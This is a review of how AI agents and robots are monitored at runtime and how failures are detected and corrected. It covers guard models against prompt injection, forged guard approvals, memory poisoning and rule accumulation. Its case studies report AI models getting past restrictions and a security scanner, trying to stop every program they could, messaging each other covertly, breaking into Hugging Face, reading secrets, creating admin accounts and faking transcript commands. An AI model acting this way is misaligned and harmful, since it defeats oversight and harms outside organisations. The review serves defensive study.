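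In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, TS-Guard, to read the user's request, the history and the next proposed tool call. It writes a short analysis and judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an injected instruction, and how safe the call is. A procedure called TS-Flow returns these findings to the agent before the call takes effect. They compared TS-Flow with LlamaFirewall, which ends the run when it detects a problem. The table shows the results on AgentDojo for an agent using GPT-4o, with TS-Guard used in both cases.

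| Response to a detection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the run (LlamaFirewall) | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback (TS-Flow) | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Feedback stopped almost as many attacks as ending the run did, and the agent completed twice as many tasks as when the run was ended. With a smaller agent model, Qwen2.5-14B, feedback left task completion almost unchanged, at about 43 per cent, while ending runs lowered it to 36 per cent.

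Another test by Mou and colleagues supports the case for detailed verdicts. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which plants injections in the results of tool calls, 86.5 per cent of attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded without a guard. When the agent received only a safety rating, 26.0 per cent succeeded. When it also received the analysis and the suspected cause, the figure fell to 7.0 per cent, and task completion rose from 52 to 58 per cent. (TS-Guard's training data included some ASB runs, which may have helped it on this benchmark.)

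### Proceed, update or refuse

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, give the guard a third option besides allowing and refusing. Their system, TRIAD, works as follows:

1. The agent proposes a plan and a tool call.
2. A guard model, Tri-Guard, reads them with the history and answers "proceed", "update" or "refuse", with written reasons.
3. After "proceed", the call goes ahead. After "refuse", the agent explains its refusal and the task ends.
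4. After "update", the agent reads the reasons and proposes a new plan, which goes back to the guard.
5. If the guard answers "update" three times in a row, the run ends without the call.

TRIAD's last step is safer than that of the design Sah and colleagues tested, which carried out the agent's final proposal after three refusals. TRIAD also seldom reaches this step. Of 1,885 "update" decisions, 93.4 per cent led to "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and 2.5 per cent reached the limit.

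TRIAD reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 74.5 to 10.4 per cent and raised task completion from 28.5 to 68.6 per cent, averaged over four agents and two types of prompt injection. The table covers injections hidden in tool results. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of user tasks completed.

| Agent | No guard | ToolSafe | TRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 99% / 2% | 10% / 16% | 6% / 62% |
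| Kimi 2.5 | 60% / 58% | 3% / 10% | 8% / 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% / 36% | 5% / 10% | 6% / 81% |
| GPT-5.1 | 27% / 70% | Not reported | 11% / 73% |

ToolSafe looks much worse here than in its developers' tests, where its feedback maintained or raised task completion. Sun and colleagues describe that feedback as mainly a generic hint to try safer tools. But they were testing a rival system, with different agents and modified benchmark settings, so the comparison should be repeated independently. GPT-5.1 also gained little in task completion, perhaps because it already resisted most of these attacks.

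Whether the loop works depends on the guard. When Tri-Guard's underlying model was used without the extra training, only about 5 per cent of attacks succeeded, but the agents completed just 26 per cent of tasks because the guard refused plans they could have corrected. With training, the guard returned more plans for revision, but the share of attacks that succeeded roughly doubled. A developer of an assistant that can make payments might reasonably prefer the stricter guard.

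None of these attacks adapted to the guard. An attacker could also forge feedback that reaches the agent as text, for example by writing in an email that the guard has approved a payment. The gate should therefore take the guard's decision directly from the guard, never from what the agent has read about it.

### Switching back and forth

An agent can also adapt too often. Suppose the rover distrusts its radiation sensor whenever the error at the test source is above 20. If the error fluctuates around 20, the rover will keep abandoning and resuming its inspection. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which uses one threshold for leaving a state and a stricter one for returning to it. In this example, the rover stops trusting the sensor when the error rises above 20 and trusts it again only when the error falls below 10.

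| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 18 | 22 | 19 | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| One threshold | Trust | Distrust | Trust | Distrust | Trust | Trust |
| Two thresholds | Trust | Distrust | Distrust | Distrust | Distrust | Trust |

Using two thresholds instead of one reduces the number of switches from four to two. The soft and hard limits of the Restore Invariant Approach can serve the same purpose. Eberhardinger and colleagues give the example of a hard limit at x < 15 and a soft limit at x < 10. If a repair brings x down only to 14.9, the next small disturbance will trigger another repair, so the controller should aim for the soft limit.

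It also helps if the rover waits for three good checks in a row before it trusts the sensor again. A faulty sensor that passes a single check 30 per cent of the time will pass three in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time if the results are independent. They may not be, because a sensor that fails only when hot could pass every check at a cool entrance. The rover should normally switch to the safe option without waiting, because a delay would prolong the danger.

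Thresholds don't prevent instability when several agents correct the same problem. Suppose a power grid is short of 10 megawatts and ten plants each try to make up the whole shortage. They add 100 megawatts and create a surplus of 90, which they then overcorrect in the same way. If n plants each correct a share g of the error e,

next error = (1 − ng)e

The error shrinks only if ng is between 0 and 2. With ten plants and a share of 0.05, the error halves with each correction. This assumes that each correction takes full effect before the next measurement, so slow plants need to wait longer before measuring again or make smaller corrections.

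An agent's response to a detection can remove the evidence that prompted it. The rover measures 257 at a waypoint and drives to the entrance, where the reading is 20. If its rule depends only on the current reading, it will conclude that it is safe to continue, drive back, and measure 257 again. Two thresholds would not break this cycle, because 20 is below any sensible limit. The rover has to store the high reading as a fact about that waypoint, along with the earliest time it may return.

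## How detections revise rules, detectors and trained behaviour

If the invoice-paying assistant catches a fraudulent invoice but stores nothing about it, the assistant will be no better prepared for the next similar one. A detection can have a lasting effect by changing a written rule, the agent's instructions or code, the detector, or the weights of the neural network that chooses the actions. A developer can read a bad rule and delete it, but a harmful change to the network's weights is hard to find, and undoing it usually means restoring an earlier version.

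### From an incident to a new rule

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes software that responds to an incident and then writes a rule to prevent the next one. Developers first describe expected incidents in short, structured English. Each description names the tool that triggers a check, the condition that counts as an incident, and the remedy.

In one example, a user asks an agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, and AIR responds in four steps:

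1. **Detect.** After each tool call, AIR selects the descriptions that apply to that tool. The agent's own language model inspects the folder and the recent history, and judges whether the agent has exposed a sensitive file.
2. **Contain.** The agent follows the remedy and deletes the copy.
3. **Recover.** The agent confirms that no other sensitive files remain exposed. AIR then ends the original task.
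4. **Prevent.** The model receives the plan, the tool call, the state of the folder and the condition that was met, and writes a guardrail. AIR checks every later plan against this guardrail before the agent acts.

The guardrail in this example blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders. It can prevent harm, whereas the original description could only detect harm after it occurred. But it is broader than the incident, because system directories contain many harmless files that an agent may have good reason to copy.

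### How well AIR worked

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. One wrote and ran code, one did chores in a simulated home, and one used a web browser. The tasks came from public collections of risky requests. Many of the tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or was not capable of the harm. People judged whether an incident had occurred and whether the response had worked. The percentages in the table are shares of all incidents.

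| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 96% | See below | 94% |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 94% | 91% | 91% |

Most of the code agent's incidents, such as deleting a file, were irreversible. AIR repaired all 122 of the reversible ones.

These rates are high partly because the researchers wrote the descriptions from the collections' own lists of risks, so AIR already had descriptions of the kinds of incident it had to detect. When GPT-5 wrote the descriptions instead, given some examples, detection was 85 per cent for code, 96 per cent for the household and 89 per cent for the browser. Some of its descriptions were too narrow, such as one about a metal fork in a microwave that would miss other dangerous objects. Others included impossible remedies, such as restoring a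 deleted file.

When the agents had to work out their own repairs instead of using remedies written in advance, their success rate fell from 92 to 81 per cent on household tasks and from 98 to 77 per cent on browser tasks.

To test prevention over time, Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times and let the guardrails accumulate.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Guardrails |
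|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine guardrails stopped 54 incidents, so each must cover a family of similar tasks. But every round used the same tasks, so the test does not show how well the guardrails would work on new ones. A guardrail that blocked everything would also have reduced the incidents to zero.

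In a separate test on harmless tasks, AIR raised no false alarms in 50 household and 35 browser tasks. Xiao and colleagues do not say whether the generated guardrails, which are the rules most likely to block useful work, were active in this test. The browser result is weak evidence because the agent completed only eight of the 35 tasks. A true false-alarm rate of nearly 6 per cent could still produce none in 50 household tasks. The checks also made harmless tasks take 40 to 44 per cent longer.

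### Mining rules from repeated violations

AIR can write a guardrail after a single incident and adopt it without review. Specification mining looks for patterns across many runs and proposes rules for people to accept or reject. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) argues that repeated violations show where a specification is incomplete. If an agent keeps trying to refund customers before they have returned their goods, perhaps nobody wrote down the requirement to check for the return.

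The evidence for a candidate rule can come from successful runs, failed runs, documentation and comments from people. After review, developers can add the rule to the agent's prompt, the conditions for using a tool, the monitor, or the tests they repeat after each change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant looked up the supplier's account before paying in 294 of 300 acceptable runs, but in only two of ten runs that ended in a wrong payment. Mining software might propose the rule "no payment without an earlier lookup in the same run". This rule would have stopped eight of the ten wrong payments and interrupted six acceptable runs. A reviewer finds that in those six runs the assistant had looked up the same supplier the day before, so she changes the rule to accept any lookup from the past 24 hours.

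The software also finds that nine of the ten wrong payments were made in March, and proposes banning payments in March. The reviewer rejects the rule because she knows that one fraudster was active that month. She could not have told from the data alone which of the two patterns was a coincidence.

A pattern can also come from the way the software records a run. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that no agent may acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a file and lets a helper agent work on it. Depending on whether the log records the release before the helper starts or after it finishes, the same run obeys or breaks the rule. Software that mined rules from these logs might learn how the logging code works instead of what the task requires.

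Barke and Murali's essay sets out a research agenda and reports no experiment, so it does not show how many candidates would be wrong, how often reviewers would notice, or whether the adopted rules would prevent failures. Reviewers may start approving candidates without reading them, just as supervisors dismiss alarms when there are too many. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, call this "approval fatigue".

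### Proposing changes to the prompt and code

Some failures call for a change to the agent itself. Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, presents a program that reads another agent's logs after the event and drafts changes to its prompt and code. It works as follows:

1. VIGIL reads up to 500 recent events, usually from the past 24 hours.
2. Fixed rules give each event a label and an intensity between 0 and 1. The labels have the names of emotions, so a failed reminder with a three-minute delay might count as "frustration" with an intensity of 0.9.
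3. The intensity halves every 12 hours, so that recent problems count for more. A value of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 12 hours and to 0.2 after a day.
4. VIGIL sorts the results into strengths, opportunities and failures.
5. It writes new instructions into one marked section of the prompt and drafts changes to the code. If the edit alters even one character of a protected section, VIGIL abandons it. The code changes remain proposals for a developer to review.

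Limiting what the program can edit is a good precaution and would be worth copying even if the emotional labels turned out to add nothing.

There is little evidence that VIGIL works. Cruz tested it on Robin-A, a reminder-setting agent built for the test. Before the changes, Robin-A told the user in all 12 cases that it had set the reminder, without waiting for the reminder service to confirm this. After the changes it no longer did so, and the average delay before confirmation fell from 97 to 8 seconds.

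The test covered one agent and one repeat run, and did not compare VIGIL with another method. The repair drew on a pattern Cruz had already built into VIGIL, so the test does not show that VIGIL can fix a fault Cruz had not foreseen. The shorter delay is also hard to interpret, because waiting for a confirmation does not make it arrive sooner, and Cruz says inconsistent timestamps had made the delays unreliable to calculate.

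During the test, a programming error crashed VIGIL's diagnostic tool. VIGIL reported the error and suggested a correction, which a person then made by hand. This is useful to a developer, but although Cruz describes the system as "self-healing", it can't yet repair agents unattended.

### Updating the monitor and the network together

A robot that moves to a new home will encounter objects it never trained on. If developers retrain its neural network to recognise them, they must also update the monitor, or it will keep flagging those objects as unfamiliar. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) calls its solution active monitoring because the monitor requests labels from a person while the system runs.

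Their monitor reads the values inside a network that classifies images. For each class, it groups the values from training images into clusters, and stores each cluster's centre c and its half-width r in every dimension. The distance of a new image with values p is

distance = the largest of |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ over all dimensions i

If the centre is (2, 5), the half-widths are (1, 2) and the new values are (3.5, 6), the two ratios are 1.5 and 0.5, so the distance is 1.5. The monitor uses the nearest cluster of the class the network predicted, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, initially 1. A person then supplies the correct label, and the next step depends on whether the network was right.

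- **The network was right.** The alarm was false. If fewer than 90 per cent of the monitor's alarms have been correct, the software adjusts the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class.
- **The network was wrong.** The image goes into the training data. Once there are enough images of a new class, the software retrains a copy of the network to recognise it and rebuilds the monitor. It also retrains the copy if its performance drops too far.

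The retrained copy supports the monitor and is not meant to replace the original network.

Lukina and colleagues tested the method on five image collections, with networks that initially knew about half the classes. Between 67 and 81 per cent of the monitor's alarms were correct, and it had a higher share of correct alarms than the three other monitors on four of the five collections. On handwritten digits, 81 per cent of its alarms were correct, compared with 48 per cent of random alarms, because unfamiliar images were so common. If a robot rarely encountered anything new, a much larger share of its monitor's alarms would be false.

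Learning from relatively few labels also reduced accuracy. On traffic signs, the adapted network classified 87 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 88 per cent for a network trained on every class from the start. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 54 and 79 per cent. The method also relies on a person being always available and always right. For the digits, that person had to supply up to 3,000 labels.

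### Retraining a robot on its failures

A recording of a failed run shows what a robot did wrong, but not what it should have done. *FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses successful demonstrations to teach the robot how to move, and failed runs only to teach it when to change course. It leaves the original policy, π0.5, unchanged and adds a small network between the policy's internal features and the robot's movements.

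1. They run the policy until they have 50 successes and 50 failures for each task.
2. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, looks at images from each failed run and marks where the failure began. In simulation, its mark was within one short batch of movements of a person's in 80 per cent of the failures.
3. The small network learns to choose between eight corrections and no correction. Before a failure begins, it should choose none. Afterwards, it should choose one that moves the features towards those of successful runs, but not further than necessary.
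4. The demonstrations keep the corrections realistic, because the corrected features must still produce movements like those in the demonstrations.

The table shows average success rates on four simulated tasks and three real ones.

| Policy | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 41.1% |
| Small network, trained on successes only | 49.3% | 43.3% |
| Small network, trained on failures too | 60.5% | 57.8% |

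The middle row suggests that the improvement came from the failures and not just from the extra network or longer training. The real-robot average comes from 90 trials per policy, so the overall gain is probably genuine. But each task had only 30 of those trials, and the gain on any single task could be due to chance.

In this experiment, GPT-5.5 marked the failures after the runs were over, and the researchers knew how each run had ended. They did not use a live monitor. A developer who trained on a monitor's alarms instead would also train on its false alarms.

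Yu and colleagues provide some evidence that poor labels do harm. They tried a different method that adds "success: True" or "success: False" to the robot's instructions during training. The success rate in simulation fell to 40.8 per cent when they applied the final outcome to the whole run, so that good early movements in a failed run counted as failure, and to 46.0 per cent when they labelled each part separately. Better labels seem to have helped, although both versions did worse than the original policy.

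After a failure, developers can also re-examine the original training data. Agia uses influence functions, which estimate how a policy's success rate would change if a particular demonstration were left out of its training. Developers can use these estimates to find and remove demonstrations that misled the robot, for example by teaching it to rely on an irrelevant object in the background.

A robot can succeed more often after retraining without becoming safer. Lukina (2024) warns in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that existing learning methods focus on recovering lost performance and leave systems open to safety violations. A retrained robot might, for example, complete more tasks by moving faster near people. Developers should therefore repeat the safety tests after retraining and recalibrate any detector fitted to the old policy.

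Training an agent against a monitor's verdicts can teach it to pass the monitor's checks rather than to behave well, so some developers keep certain signals out of training.

### False alarms stored as facts

When failures are rare, most alarms can be false. If every alarm produced a permanent rule, most rules would then come from runs where nothing was wrong.

Such a rule can also prevent its own correction. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags Acme's new bank account as fraudulent and stores this as a fact. The gate then blocks every payment to the account, so Acme can never confirm that it received one. Each blocked payment adds another incident to Acme's record, which makes the account look more suspicious every month.

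The remedy is to store the alarm separately from the conclusion. An entry such as "The monitor flagged this account on 3 May, cause not confirmed" is true even if the alarm was false. The entry should become a rule only after someone has phoned Acme. Until then, a temporary block that expires after a few days would limit the harm from either mistake.

Stored facts also need a source and a date. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that checks a user's calendar early in a conversation and schedules a meeting much later, by which time the user may no longer be free. Recording the source also lets a developer who discovers a false alarm find and withdraw every rule that came from it.

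A remedy also has to preserve the evidence needed to check whether the detection was correct. In one of AIR's example remedies, the agent deletes a suspicious email from the inbox. If the email was genuine, the user loses the message and the means of discovering the mistake, so quarantining it is better.

### Incidents planted by an attacker

An attacker who can provoke a fallback can also try to provoke a lasting rule. The assistant could correctly detect a crude fake invoice in Acme's name but draw the wrong lesson and write a rule against paying Acme at all. An attacker might also try to plant false information directly in the knowledge base, such as a note that a certain account has passed all checks. The assistant might then trust that account months later, when the email that introduced the note is long gone.

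Nguyen and colleagues include this kind of attack, known as memory poisoning, among nine categories of risk to teams of agents. They report finding few established countermeasures in the security frameworks they reviewed. They compiled the list through threat modelling with the help of generative AI, rather than from measured attacks, so it does not show how common such attacks are.

To guard against these attacks, only the monitor and authorised people should be able to write to the knowledge base. Text from an outsider can be stored as evidence, but the agent should never treat it as an instruction. A new rule should cover only what the investigation confirmed. In the fake invoice, the account number is part of the fraud, while Acme's name is only something the attacker typed, so the rule should block the account but not Acme.

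A developer who keeps dated copies of the knowledge base can restore the version from before an attack. The developer must then review what the agent learned after that copy was made, since some of it will be worth keeping.

### Rules that pile up

Each new rule may seem harmless by itself. But if a rule wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of acceptable runs, and 40 such rules make their mistakes independently, the share of acceptable runs that at least one rule blocks is

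1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 per cent

Incidents add rules, but nothing removes them automatically, and supervisors seldom get credit for deleting a safeguard. On a fixed set of tasks, AIR's guardrails stopped accumulating after the second round, but an agent that keeps receiving new kinds of task may keep adding rules.

Before adopting a rule, a developer can test it on records of past acceptable runs. If it blocks none of 300 representative runs, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that it would block fewer than 1 per cent of such runs. This test doesn't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, so the developer still needs to try the rule on a live agent.

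After adopting a rule, the developer should count how often it blocks an action and how often the block was right. Such an audit exposed the faulty baggage gate in Reddy and colleagues' airline tests. A rule that has blocked nothing for a year may be obsolete, or it may guard against something rare and disastrous. The record of the incident that led to the rule helps the developer tell which. If the developer is still unsure and the action is reversible, they can set the rule to log violations without blocking them.

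### Detectors that get used to decline

Updating a detector on recent runs keeps it suited to current conditions, but it can make a slow decline look normal. Suppose the rover's radiation sensor should read 100 at a test source, but its reading falls by 4 every month. A detector that allows a difference of 10 from last month's reading will never raise an alarm, while one that allows the same difference from the original 100 will raise an alarm in the third month, when the sensor reads 88. An intruder who can influence the readings could produce the same slow change on purpose.

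Active monitoring may have this weakness because its thresholds can only rise between retrainings. If a camera lens slowly gets dirty while the network still classifies most images correctly, the person will mark the resulting alarms as false, and the monitor will come to accept dirtier images. Lukina and colleagues did not test this case. As a safeguard, they check the network on labelled images kept out of training, but those images come only from the monitor's alarms. A monitor that has become too tolerant would therefore stop supplying the images that could reveal the problem.

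VIGIL could miss a slow decline for a different reason. It normally discards events with an intensity below 0.25, so a small delay that affects every reminder might leave no record. Adding up small deviations, as the cumulative sum does, would preserve that information.

The main remedy is a reference that stays the same when the detector is updated. Developers can keep the original calibration runs and a collection of confirmed failures, and test every new version of the detector on both. If the new version misses failures that the old one caught, they should find out why before using it. Sometimes the reference has to change, for instance when engineers fit a new type of sensor, but a person should make that decision and record the reason.

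## How soon failures were noticed in deployed systems

Most of the detection delays in earlier sections come from simulations and recorded runs, where researchers know when the failure began and look at every alarm. In a deployed system, a failure can begin without anyone knowing, and an alarm has to reach someone willing to act on it.

### A deadlock aboard Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA let its Remote Agent software control the Deep Space 1 probe and tested it with several simulated hardware faults. Remote Agent identified them by model-based diagnosis and responded without help from Earth. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and found a way to steer without a thruster that was stuck shut.

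The real failure was in Remote Agent itself. On 18 May, the second day, it did not switch off the ion engine when its plan required, because two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other (a deadlock). The diagnosis component had models of the spacecraft's hardware but not of Remote Agent's own software, so it detected no fault. Engineers on the ground noticed from telemetry that the engine was still running and found the cause within a day.

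The deadlock depended on a coincidence of timing that had never occurred in ground testing. The engineers judged it unlikely to happen again, left the code as it was, and completed the remaining tests in a shorter run on 21 May. A separate program with a simple deadline rule, such as "the engine must stop within a minute of the planned time", could have reported the problem without anyone having to read the telemetry.

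### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a language model that can work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored their use. The model did things that no test before deployment had revealed.

In one case, a model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the results only to an internal chat. It published them on a public website instead, after spending about an hour getting past the restrictions that should have prevented this. A monitor that followed the whole run could have stopped it during that hour. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results, but the fast detection helped very little because other people working on the same public challenge had already read the post, and six later record-setting entries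 cite it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. When a security scanner blocked the first attempt, the model worked around the scanner. It wrote that it was doing this in both its comments to the user and its reasoning, so a monitor would not have needed to infer its intention from its actions alone.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July 2026. The account gives no dates for the incidents or the pause, so the delay between them can't be calculated and compared with the other cases.

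OpenAI gives no detection rate. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. The comparison is rough because the model did not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, but says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

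OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. One miss was a command to stop every program the model had permission to stop on a shared computing system. The command timed out before it took effect. The rating seems to reflect what happened rather than what the command would have done if it had worked.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and was relying on an isolated computing environment to contain them.

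The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to exchange messages through a server that supplied software packages. Many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

OpenAI's staff or tools noticed something wrong on four occasions, three of them before the break-in.

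| Date | What they noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the package server | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, rebuilt it and blocked the flaws they knew of |
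| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |

After the June alert, responders correctly traced the activity to a particular evaluation and recognized that its agents were using the package server to communicate. They had two weeks before the break-in, but did not treat the activity as a reason to stop the evaluation. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

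The July repair addressed the server but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's senior incident staff did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents had reached the internet again by just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

The alert on 19 July concerned later activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. The activity continued while responders were investigating. Between the alert at 12:03 and 17:37, when the first runs were stopped, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a server and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

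### What outside investigators found

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. More than 50 agents had joined the message board within hours of its first message, so a monitor that only counted how often agents wrote to the package server might have detected unusual activity on the first evening.

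OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored them. The agents believed this program would check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

The investigators also found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command from the real one. All of this falsification was on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. The two reports may refer to different records, but either way a developer should compare an agent's transcript with a log that the agent can't influence.

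Wijk and colleagues had access to over a thousand transcripts, too many to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned changes, so the evidence for the delays at OpenAI comes from the company's own account.

### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

The same events were an intrusion for Hugging Face, which did not know about OpenAI's evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the discovery to an anomaly detector whose alerts go to a language model that separates likely attacks from noise. A combination of signals revealed the break-in.

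According to OpenAI's timeline, the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server occurred at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of a longer report that Hugging Face released on 27 July, puts the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. The agents were therefore active inside Hugging Face's systems for up to about 58 hours.

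Accounts differ on why it took that long. According to noze, several security systems produced signals, but nothing combined them or raised their priority during the attack. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the software did combine the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

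The agents' failed attempts also made the successful ones harder to find. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face as saying that its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agent kept trying new routes. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, including 7,677 from 11 July. At that day's average of just over five actions a minute, a responder who took half an hour to react would have been about 160 actions behind.

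Hugging Face then used language-model agents to reconstruct the attack from its logs in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before they need it.

Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could identify the cause from its own records alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the company's agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server. By then, nine days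 had passed since the break-in.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and removed the package server from the research environment. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July.

OpenAI's monitoring of models' written reasoning also focused on its staff's use of them for coding, and covered research such as this evaluation much less. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious evasion of safeguards since it restored access to its long-running model. The limited monitoring of research helps to explain that statement, which covered a different use from the one that had gone wrong.

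OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June responders would probably have had to pause the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

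OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the monitor reads agents' reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and gives no false alarm rate. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate could mean many false pages.

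### A Medicare portal and a fighter aircraft

A case in Australia took longer to be noticed. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system, in service on F-16 fighters since 2014, works in seconds. The software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted, the software takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. This is a form of fallback control in which the main controller is a person. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. By the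 early 2020s, the Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

The system can act without human approval because its problem is unusually well defined. The terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and a brief climb seldom does any harm, so false alarms matter little if the designers keep them rare. Stopping an AI evaluation is also usually harmless, but it is much harder to specify in advance what should trigger the stop. The number of pilots saved leaves out needless interventions, which a fair assessment of the monitor would have to include.

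### Comparing the delays

| Case | Who or what noticed | Delay before they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 about to hit the ground | On-board software | None (it acts before impact) |
| Deep Space 1 deadlock | Engineers reading telemetry | Less than a day |
| Break-in, at Hugging Face | Anomaly detector and language model | At most 58 hours |
| Break-in, at OpenAI | Monitoring tool, then a match between stolen passwords and keys | 8 days to an alert, 9 to the cause |
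| Medicare portal | OpenAI | At least 44 days |

The measured delay depends on which events are counted as the start of the failure and its detection. In OpenAI's case, the alert of 19 July came eight days after the break-in, more than eleven days after agents regained access to the internet, and nearly eight weeks after the internal team observed similar behaviour in May. If the May observation counts as the detection, OpenAI could be said to have noticed almost at once.

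These cases can't show how long detection usually takes, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and chose to report. The same table drawn up at the end of July would have left out the Medicare case, even though it had already happened, and the longest delay would have been nine days.

The June alert at OpenAI is only one case, but it shows that a monitor can raise a correct alarm, and people can trace it to the right source, without anyone stopping the agent. To find out how often this happens, a developer could cause harmless failures at known times, as NASA did with simulated faults on Deep Space 1, and measure how long it takes for someone to act. OpenAI plans similar automated tests to check regularly whether its detection and other controls work.
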